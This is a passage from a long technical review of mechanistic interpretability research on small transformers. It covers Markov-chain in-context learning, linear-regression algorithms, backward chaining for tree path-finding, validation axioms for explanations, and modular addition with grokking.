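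They then traced the circuits by ablating one connection at a time. The results fit together as follows.

| Phase | First attention layer | Second attention layer | How the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Spreads over the sequence | Not needed | The first MLP converts average state frequencies into probabilities, almost ignoring the current state |
| 1-Mem | Spreads over the sequence | Minor role | Both MLPs combine those frequencies with the current state |
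| 2-Gen | Attends to the previous state | Attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one | An induction head averages what came next |
| 2-Mem | Attends to the previous state | Spreads over the sequence | The network averages a code for each pair into a summary of the chain, and the second MLP combines it with the current state |

Attention alone would not distinguish 1-Gen from 1-Mem. At large $K$, the outputs don't distinguish them well either, because both predictors then give every state nearly the same probability. The circuits do distinguish them, because the current state plays a different role in each.

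Activation patching supports the account of 2-Mem. When Gibson and colleagues copied the summary from a run on one chain's sequence into a run on another's, the network predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. The circuit was found in a network trained on 32 chains, and it fits networks trained on 64 or 128 less well. Those networks needed many more connections to recover their performance, although patching the summary still worked in them.

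An output close to 2-Gen is good evidence that a network uses pair statistics, but it doesn't show that the network has an induction head. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to spread its weight evenly, which makes an induction head impossible. The same four phases still appeared, provided that the residual stream had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all the entries of a ten-by-ten transition matrix. The memorising circuit can evidently learn to generalise when it has enough space and is trained on enough different chains.

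### A mixture of two predictors

Between phases, the outputs match no single predictor. Park and colleagues described them with a weighted average of all four predictors, choosing new weights at each stage of training, and obtained almost perfect fits. Weights chosen using only the training chains also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. But because the weights are refitted at every stage, the average describes the transition without explaining when it should happen.

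*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate fits with one formula and used three tasks. In the simplest, the network is given balls drawn from one of $K$ urns and predicts the type of the next ball. The memorising predictor $M$ averages over the urns used in training, weighting each by how well it fits the balls so far. The generalising predictor $G$ uses smoothed counts of each type of ball drawn so far. The other two tasks, linear regression and classification, have their own versions of $M$ and $G$.

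For a network with outputs $h$, they define a relative distance:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

Here $d$ is a symmetric version of KL divergence, or Euclidean distance when the outputs are not probabilities. The measure is 0 if the network matches $G$ and 1 if it matches $M$. A value of ½ could mean that the network lies between the two predictors or far from both, so Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances.

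Their surrogate model treats training as a gradual weighing of evidence between the two predictors. Its prediction is

$$h^{\text{pred}} = \sigma(\eta)\,M + (1-\sigma(\eta))\,G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\left(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of training steps. The first part of $\eta$ represents evidence. $L_G - L_M$ is the amount by which memorising beats generalising on the training tasks, and its influence grows with training. The second part is a penalty for complexity. $C_M$ and $C_G$ are the sizes of the two predictors, including any stored data, after compression by standard software. Memorising more urns takes more storage, so the penalty on $M$ grows with $K$.

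The model is called hierarchical Bayesian because it averages two predictors that are themselves Bayesian averages. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence and the network generalises. The evidence can later overcome the penalty, and the network then starts to memorise.

The formula's only free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the outputs of some checkpoints from 11 training runs, without using the network's weights. The fitted formula also predicted the outputs of other checkpoints well. Across many variations of network width, context length and task size, the averages were an $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and an agreement of 0.92 for classification.

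The formula also predicts when generalisation will fade. The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta = 0$, which happens at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\left(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The formula predicted that this time would grow faster than linearly with the number of urns, and it did. In the last two cases measured, however, the networks took longer to start memorising than predicted. With enough urns, $M$ and $G$ make almost the same predictions, so $L_G - L_M$ approaches zero and generalisation could last indefinitely. For their chains, Gibson and colleagues instead attribute lasting generalisation to the network running out of capacity. The formula has no explicit limit on storage, although the fitted penalty $\beta$ falls as the MLPs get wider.

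A close fit does not mean that the network contains two separate predictors and a mechanism for adjusting the balance between them. Wurgaft and colleagues use the model to explain why a strategy comes to dominate, which they distinguish from research into how networks implement strategies. They also describe as a crucial limitation the model's assumption of a simple relationship between a predictor's compressed size and how hard it is to implement in a transformer. Pair counting, for example, has a very short program but requires attention in two layers to work together. They tested the model only on sequences from the training tasks, and in settings where two predictors account for most of the behaviour.

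### Which algorithm performs linear regression?

Research on linear regression shows how output comparisons can mislead. The prompt gives examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $y_i$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector $x_i$, and the transformer has to predict $y$ for a new vector $x_q$. The weights differ from prompt to prompt, so the network must infer them from the examples. The main candidate algorithms are:

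- Least squares, which directly calculates the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples.
- Ridge regression, which does the same but adds a penalty for large weights.
- Gradient descent, which starts from a guess, usually zero, and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.
- Newton-like methods, which take account of the curvature of the error and so need far fewer steps.

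*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) compared a trained transformer with least squares on problems with 20 unknown weights. Least squares has no error once it has 20 examples, while the transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The match was close, but it did not show how the network did the calculation.

Gradient descent was an attractive answer because attention can carry it out. Starting from zero, one step with step size $\eta$ gives the weights $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for the new vector is

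$$w \cdot x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

A linear attention head, which has no softmax, computes exactly this sum if $x_q$ is the query, the $x_i$ are the keys and the $y_i$ are the values. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) adds that calculating the answer directly requires division, whereas gradient descent needs only multiplication and addition, which suit attention well.

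Early evidence supported this idea but did not rule out other algorithms. As *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts, Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers' outputs closely matched both gradient descent and ridge regression, while von Oswald and colleagues found networks that approximated gradient descent but could also learn to correct for curvature. In 2023, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved that the best possible weights for a single layer of linear attention implement one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix rescales the step by different amounts in different directions.

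*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared successive layers of a transformer with successive steps of an iterative Newton method and of gradient descent. The layers matched the Newton method, and each middle layer corresponded to about three steps. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match the layers.

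#### Why several algorithms fit

With plenty of examples and little noise, least squares and ridge regression give almost the same answer, and the iterative methods converge on the same weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that ridge regression gives the best possible prediction when the weights and the noise follow normal distributions, as they do in many of these experiments. Any well-trained network should therefore come close to ridge regression, whatever it computes internally.

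Even the speed of convergence may not distinguish the algorithms when the inputs vary equally in every direction, because gradient descent can then reach the answer in one step. Suppose instead the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. With a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent removes only 1 per cent of the remaining error in the second direction, so 37 per cent is left after 100 steps. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction at each step, so starting from 0.99 it leaves less than 0.01 per cent after ten steps. Fu and colleagues found that transformers could also learn on such uneven data. This finding favours Newton's method over plain gradient descent as an explanation of what the transformers compute.

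#### Inputs that separate them

The Newton account fits less well when transformers are tested at high precision. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noise-free problems with five unknowns. At first, adding layers improved precision faster than adding steps of gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues would predict. But 64 layers did hardly better than 32, and the squared error stopped falling at around $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent went on to reach almost a million times better precision.

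Changing the scale of the problem reduced accuracy even more. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the target values by ten, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of $10^8$. If gradient descent starts from zero, its answers scale with the targets, so its squared error after a fixed number of steps should grow only a hundredfold. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers trained in the standard way do not run standard numerical algorithms.

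The evidence rules out an exact implementation but probably not an approximate one, because a transformer that approximated the necessary multiplications well only over the training range would also stop improving and fail on larger numbers. Liu and colleagues also prove that one single-head softmax attention layer cannot exactly square every number.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, found that trained transformers fail when the distribution of prompts changes. Least squares should not fail in this way, because it uses only the examples in the prompt. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the finding as consistent with memorisation rather than an algorithm.

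A match in outputs is also consistent with an algorithm whose settings suit only the training data. The matrix in preconditioned gradient descent, for instance, is part of the network's weights and can be wrong for new inputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) showed that a simplified transformer can learn regression and still fail when the distribution of the inputs $x_i$ changes. Larger transformers performed better under such changes, especially after training on varied distributions.

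Another test uses inputs designed to make a predictor fail. If a transformer and a classical algorithm work the same way, an input that misleads one should often mislead the other. According to *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), experiments in 2024 found that such inputs transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and also between transformers trained from different seeds. These transformers may therefore not all use the same algorithm.

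The clearest identifications come from linear attention, where researchers can work with the equations directly. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, studied a one-layer model that writes out its successive estimates of the weights. They trained it first to imitate gradient descent and then to approach the correct weights, and proved that it ends up approximating the Heavy-Ball method, which speeds up gradient descent by adding a fraction of the previous step to each new one. The proof assumes a particular starting point and keeps one block of the network's weights fixed. It also depends on the number of examples per prompt, which Cai and Cao made proportional to the number of unknowns so that gradient descent and Heavy-Ball would converge at different rates. Earlier work had used so many examples that the inputs varied almost equally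 in every direction, and the two methods would have converged at the same rate.

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained a linear-attention transformer to fill in missing blocks of matrices, a task that includes regression. They found its update rule by expanding the trained weights algebraically, so they did not need to choose from a list of known algorithms. The same rule appeared in three different computational settings, and they proved that it converges at a Newton-like rate when the whole matrix is available. A standard transformer is much harder to expand in this way because of its softmax and MLPs.

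## Finding the algorithm inside the network and testing it by intervention

When a network's outputs fit several algorithms and its equations are too complicated to expand, researchers have to work out what each component does and then check by changing that component's activity. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) does this from start to finish for a small transformer that finds paths in trees.

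### Working backwards from the goal

The network reads the edges of a tree, followed by a goal and the root. It then writes the path from root to goal, one node at a time. Each tree has 16 nodes, no node has more than two children, and the goal is always a leaf (a node with no children). The network has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones. It can't have memorised every possible tree, since there are about 21 trillion ways to label even an unbranched chain of 16 nodes.

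A network that worked forwards from the root would have to choose a branch at every fork. Working backwards from the goal involves no choices, because each node has only one parent. The trained network works backwards, an algorithm known as backward chaining. Take a small tree with root A and goal F:

> E → F, C → E, B → D, A → C, A → B. Goal: F. Start: A.

Layer 1 does two things. At the second node of each edge it stores the first node, so the position of F in "E → F" now also holds E. At the final position, where the network has to predict the next node, it stores the goal. Each later layer climbs one edge:

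| Layer | Edge that the head finds | Chain at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (it copies the goal) | F |
| 2 | E → F | E, F |
| 3 | C → E | C, E, F |
| 4 | A → C | A, C, E, F |

The chain has now reached A, so the heads in layers 5 and 6 stop climbing. The network outputs C, the node just below A. It then repeats the process with C as the current node and outputs E, then F.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree "deduction heads". They are induction heads in reverse, because they copy what came before an item's earlier occurrence instead of what came after it. With six layers, the network has up to five deduction heads and can climb at most five edges.

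The evidence for what layer 1 does comes from probes. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to read a whole edge from the position of its second node and measured its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions. The score rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. It reached only 0.19 at the position of the first node, which can't receive information from later positions. The score of a probe for the goal at the path positions rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

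For the climbing itself they used causal scrubbing, a form of patching that replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. According to backward chaining, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal and nothing else that matters. Its output should therefore be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. The score compares the network's loss (its prediction error) after the swaps with its normal loss and with the loss from uniform guessing:

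$$L_{\text{CS}} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the swaps did no harm, and the score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. This is much stronger evidence than the probe results, because the swaps change everything about the tree except the one node that should matter if the hypothesis is true.

### When the path is too long

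For longer paths, swaps in the first four layers still did little damage, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the network confidently wrong. Those two heads must therefore do something else on such paths.

The network also builds other chains in advance and stores them at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, or nodes whose information it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. At each one, the network starts at a node and climbs from there. Suppose the path is A → C → E → F → G → H → I → J. By the end of layer 4, the network has climbed three edges from J at the final position, which now holds G, H, I, J. If a register token started from G, it holds C, E, F, G after the same number of steps. The two chains share G, so copying the second chain to the final position extends the first one back to C, which is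 the correct next step.

The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so their starting nodes can't depend on it. Most have a default starting node. The one at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or appears later in the prompt.

A probe trained to read the expected chains from the register tokens after layer 4 had an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention maps to work out which chains to expect, so this result is not independent of those maps. In a separate test, they used patching to replace the register tokens' activity after layer 4 with activity from a run on another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little on paths of five, but it substantially weakened the network's preference for the correct node on longer paths. The preference did not disappear, so something else also contributes.

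The remaining mechanism is a shortcut that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its parent node and lowers the score of its child node. For most nodes, the gain from the edges below roughly cancels the loss from the edge above. A child of the current node has no such loss because the heads ignore the edge above it, so its score rises if it has children. The shortcut works well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf. It doesn't separate two children that both have descendants.

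Probes for the current node's children fit this account, with F1 scores of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing but left intact what the last two heads read from the edges and register tokens, the network kept most of its performance at every path length. This shows that the extra information arrives by those routes, but it is weaker evidence for the shortcut itself, because a route left intact would keep working whatever it computed.

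Although the network was trained on shuffled edge lists, the analysis covers only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. With this order, the network cannot double its reach with every layer, as in Sanford and colleagues' construction, because each edge would need to look up the edge above it, which comes later in the list, and the network cannot attend to later tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues' preliminary checks suggest that the network handles other orders in a similar way but with different register tokens.

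### What a complete explanation must satisfy

The tests of the path-finder examine one mechanism at a time. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out requirements for an explanation of a whole network. They treat the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. They also require two translators for each step, one that converts the network's activity into the program's values (much like a probe) and one that converts the values back into activity. The explanation must then satisfy four axioms:

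1. If the program runs from the input up to a given step, its values match the network's at that step.
2. If a single step of the program starts from the network's own values, its result matches the network's next values.
3. If the program replaces the network's first few steps, the network's final answer stays the same.
4. If the program replaces only one step, the final answer stays the same.

Each axiom allows an error rate $\epsilon$, the share of inputs on which it may fail. Researchers can estimate this rate by running test inputs and counting the failures.

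Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems, which ask whether a formula is satisfiable. Each clause in the formula contains two variables or their negations, and the formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or b)" is satisfiable by making b true, but adding "(a or not b) and (not a or not b)" makes it unsatisfiable. The formulas in the study had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76 per cent of new ones correctly.

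They found that the network first parses the formula and then evaluates it. In the first layer, the position of each clause's second variable collects information about the first variable, so that it holds the whole clause. The second layer evaluates the formula under different assignments, of which there are 32 for five variables. Only 34 of the MLP's 512 hidden neurons noticeably affect the answer, and each responds to formulas that are true under particular assignments. One neuron, for example, becomes active when the formula is true with the first two variables true and the other three false. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active enough.

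Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of these neurons. The simpler description gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them makes the formula true. The more detailed description uses small decision trees, which can also include assignments that switch a neuron off. Each error rate in the table is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

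| Step | Internal values differ | Replacing the step changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | Less than 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate (simple lists) | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Evaluate (decision trees) | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Combine the neurons | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In the parsing rates, "(a or b)" and "(b or a)" count as the same clause. If the order must also match, the internal values differ for 85 per cent of formulas. For evaluation, a mismatch in any one of the 34 neurons counts as a failure.

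The decision trees match the neurons' behaviour more closely than the simple lists do, but the lists match the network's answers better. Together, the lists cover all 32 assignments, so the simple program always gives the correct answer and disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. Any correct 2-SAT solver would match the answers equally well, which is a good reason to trust the internal match more. The trees, however, leave gaps. One neuron's tree requires the formula to be true under assignment TTFFF and false under FTFTF, where the letters give the values of the five variables in order, and another's requires the reverse. A formula that is true under exactly these two assignments activates neither neuron, so the program built from the trees wrongly calls it unsatisfiable.

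Testing steps one at a time also hides errors that build up. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing 1 per cent of the clauses in the program's parsing step with random ones. Isolated tests of later steps gave the same results as before, because each started from the network's own correct values. But when the program ran from the beginning, its disagreement with the network's final answers rose from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent. The problem could be much worse in a deeper network. If each of 100 steps fails on 1 per cent of inputs, the single-step tests give no guarantee about the program as a whole.

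### Designing the mechanism first

Researchers can also design a mechanism by hand and then check whether training produces it. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) did this for tasks that repeat one update, $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the next input and $s_t$ is the running result. In the parity task, the result is 1 if the inputs so far contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so given 1 0 1 1, the network writes 1 1 0 1.

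To write the third result, the network needs the second result and the third input. The second result is the token it has just written, so the only difficulty is finding the third input. Cabannes and colleagues' design, which they call an iteration head, does this in two layers:

1. The first layer attends to the marker at the end of the input, which is at position 5 in this example. The token just written is at position 7. The MLP calculates 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
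2. The second layer attends to position 3 and copies the input there. Its MLP combines this input with the previous result to produce the new one.

Only the second MLP depends on the task. The attention would be the same for any update rule $F$.

Two-layer transformers with one head per layer learned attention patterns that matched the design. The patterns were almost identical for all inputs of the same length, as expected if the heads select positions rather than particular symbols. When Cabannes and colleagues removed every attention link except those in the design, the network remained perfectly accurate, which shows that those links are sufficient. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they removed either the link to the marker or the link to the matching input, so both links are necessary.

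One experiment tested the role of the second MLP by taking a network trained to copy its input and retraining only that MLP on parity. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. In other networks, the last attention layer and the output layer each computed part of the update.

Researchers who design the mechanism first may look only for what they expect. Cabannes and colleagues dealt with this by scoring how closely each network's attention followed the design, and some networks scored poorly. Networks with short vectors had trouble with the subtraction. Some of them stored each input together with the one before it, so the second layer needed to find only every other position. For parity, even one-layer transformers learned to write correct results, although an iteration head needs two layers.

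### Applying a rule to new symbols

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a network that learns a rule from one example in the prompt and applies it to new symbols. A prompt might contain these definitions:

> A = red, B = blue, D = pink, B S D = pink blue pink. What is A S B?

The rule S outputs the colour of the symbol after it, then the colour of the symbol before it, then the first of these again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The transformer has two layers that read the prompt and two that write the answer, with eight heads in each layer, and it answered 94 per cent of new problems correctly. Tang and colleagues describe its algorithm in three steps:

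1. Unbind: convert the example's output into positions. In "B S D", pink belongs to the third symbol and blue to the first, so the rule becomes "third, first, third".
2. Rebind: attach the positions in the question to its colours. In "A S B", the first symbol is red and the third is blue.
3. Produce: read out the colours in the order "third, first, third".

The last step depends mainly on one attention head. Its query encodes the position the rule specifies next, and its keys encode each colour's position in the question. The head therefore attends to the colour whose position matches and copies that colour to the output.

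If this account is right, swapping the positions that the network has attached to A and B, while keeping the head's queries fixed, should make the head attend to red instead of blue, and vice versa. Tang and colleagues made the swap, and the head's attention shifted as predicted. Shuffling the positions at random produced no such systematic shift. An intervention that produces a particular wrong answer is more informative than one that only lowers accuracy, because almost any serious damage to a network lowers its accuracy.

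However, accuracy fell only from 94 to 76 per cent, so the swap usually failed to change the answer. Tang and colleagues attribute this to two other heads that also copy colours to the output. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs because earlier work found that they matter less in similar tasks.

The mechanism is narrow. Writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced accuracy to chance, probably because the network works out each symbol's place from its position relative to the rule symbol, which was always in the middle during training. Within those limits, the mechanism seems fairly robust. A second network, with three layers on each side and rules of up to five symbols, developed the same types of head, except that one head performed the functions of two.

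### Mistakes in reading the evidence

Attention maps are easy to over-interpret. Each head in the second layer of the 2-SAT solver attends more to clauses that contain certain variables, but Palumbo and colleagues warn against inventing a purpose for each preference. The heads' direct effect on the score for "satisfiable" was always negative and hardly varied between formulas, so the decision had to come from the MLP. The first layer's maps were a better guide, but even there Palumbo and colleagues did not rely on examples. They calculated from the weights that, in every possible formula, the second variable of each clause except the first gives most of its attention to its own clause.

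Some studies inspect a network without intervening on it. In *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) followed the strongest attention links in a two-layer network and decoded what they carry to explain how the network chains logical rules. Their explanation, which relies on induction heads, is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the network's activity. Researchers have also proved that attention patterns can mislead.

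A probe may find information that the network uses only on some inputs. The path-finder's register tokens build their chains before the goal appears, so they build them for short and long paths alike, but the network relies on the chains only when the path is long.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues found that linear probes could not identify which rule a prompt defined, and took this as evidence that the network routes symbols by position without storing the rule as a single vector. The result fits their account, but a linear probe would also miss a rule that the network stored in a more complicated form.

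Ablation can put a network in a state that never occurs normally. If a head's output always has a certain size, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers that depend on that size rather than on the information in the output. Replacing the output with its average is less extreme, but an average of several distinct patterns may not resemble any of them. Causal scrubbing uses activity from another real input, which is realistic for that component but can still conflict with the rest of the network. Trying more than one method helps check whether the results depend on the choice. Tang and colleagues mainly used averages and obtained similar results with activity from randomly chosen inputs.

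The 2-SAT explanation has a related weakness. When Palumbo and colleagues read the neurons' activity, they counted anything above 0.5 as active. When they wrote the program's values back into the network, they set active neurons to 2, a level that individual neurons often don't reach. Without this boost, replacing the evaluation step changed 25 per cent of answers with the decision trees and 13.5 per cent with the simple lists. The network probably adds up moderate activity from several neurons, so the rule "satisfiable if any neuron is active" is a simplification that works only with stronger signals than the network normally produces.

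Removing any single head in Tang and colleagues' network did little harm to the answers because backup heads compensated. The researchers therefore also removed every direct input to a component except one, which finds heads that supply the same information. They went back to removing one head at a time where a component needed different information from two heads. For example, one head supplied a symbol's position and another supplied the rule symbol's position, and removing either head destroyed the information about the symbol's place in the rule.

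Backup components can also make a wrong explanation look correct. Suppose two components do the same job and a researcher has misunderstood both. Replacing either one with the wrong program does no harm, because the other still works, so the explanation passes both tests. Replacing both at once would expose the mistake. Palumbo and colleagues propose testing every combination of components, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component, and they have no efficient way to run the test.

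## Addition modulo a prime as a worked case

Adding two numbers modulo $p$ means taking the remainder after dividing their sum by $p$, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Researchers have repeatedly studied the internals of networks trained on this task since 2023, and the first widely accepted explanation of how they work has changed a good deal.

That explanation came from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

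### Adding by rotation

A clock adds modulo 12, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network does something similar. It places the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency. At $k=1$ consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and at $k=2$ each step from one number to the next covers twice the angle. The algorithm has three steps:

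1. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

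In step 3, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers that the network can store in its output weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a value that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, and most of the later disagreements are about how the network does this multiplication. Taking the remainder needs no extra step, because adding $p$ to a number turns it through $k$ full circles, back to the same place.

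For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.623. The doubled frequency puts those two further from the right answer on its circle, so adding its scores widens the lead, with totals of 2 for the right answer and 0.401 for each of them. Every frequency gives the right answer its maximum score, but different wrong answers come close at different frequencies.

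Using several frequencies matters much more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and its closest rivals 0.998. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as one of those rivals, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the closest rival 2.59, so multiplying the scores by two would be enough. That requires smaller weights, and the training method penalised large ones.

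### Evidence from weights, activations and ablation

Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies in the embedding, five of which ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered later in the network. This alone is weak evidence, since Zhong and Andreas found circular embeddings even in networks with random inner layers. The weights between the MLP and the output provide more specific evidence. They map the MLP's activity to the output along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of the weights' total size. Along each direction, $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activity. A weighted sum of five terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores across all pairs and candidate answers.

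The ablations fit this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of what the network computed was slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

They also approximated each neuron's activity by products and sums of sines and cosines at one frequency. This worked well for 433 of the 512 neurons, and substituting the approximations raised the loss by only 3 per cent. But the researchers fitted these formulas to the neurons' activity and did not derive them from the ReLU, the function each neuron applies to its input, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The evidence is therefore much stronger about what the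 MLP computes than about how.

### Measuring progress before the jump

The network shows grokking, a delayed jump in test performance that Power and colleagues had reported in 2022. It soon fitted its training pairs but did badly on the test pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when it quickly became almost perfect on them too. Judging by test accuracy alone, one would think it had suddenly found the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues tested this with two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms:

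- Restricted loss is the error that remains when the scores contain only the five key frequencies. It falls as the circuit starts to work.
- Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the scores contain everything except those frequencies. Memorised answers involve many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them. The excluded loss rises once the network relies on the circuit for its training pairs as well.

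The network memorised the training data for the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it built the circuit, so the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, but ordinary training and test loss stayed almost flat. Test loss dropped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or some other form of regularisation did not grok.

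These measures are limited because researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to track. Barez and colleagues describe this limitation as typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

Later work suggests that part of the structure appears even earlier. The 2026 paper *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* examined MLPs trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they did not generalise. The waves in each neuron's input and output weights were still correctly aligned. Idealised networks built from those alignments scored 95.8 per cent, while the original networks scored 0.40 per cent. Because the researchers supplied the clean waves, the result shows that training had produced the alignments but does not show that it had produced a working algorithm.

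Test accuracy can also overstate what a network has learned. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that starts by adding the two numbers' embeddings together, so it gives the same output for 5 + 4 and 4 + 5. Once it had memorised its training pairs, it was also right on the test pairs that were reversed training pairs, but on no others. With 75 per cent of pairs in training, about three-quarters of a random test set are reversed training pairs. Researchers using such a network should keep both orders of a pair on the same side of the split.

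### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation algorithm the "clock" and found a second one. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings together, so it cannot supply the products in step 2. The networks with constant attention still learned the task, using what the researchers called the "pizza" algorithm:

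1. Place $a$ and $b$ on a circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at angle $w(a+b)/2$.
3. Use the MLP to double that angle, giving $w(a+b)$.
4. Score each candidate answer as before.

The doubling needs absolute values instead of products, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. A pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value exactly. The resulting score is

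$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

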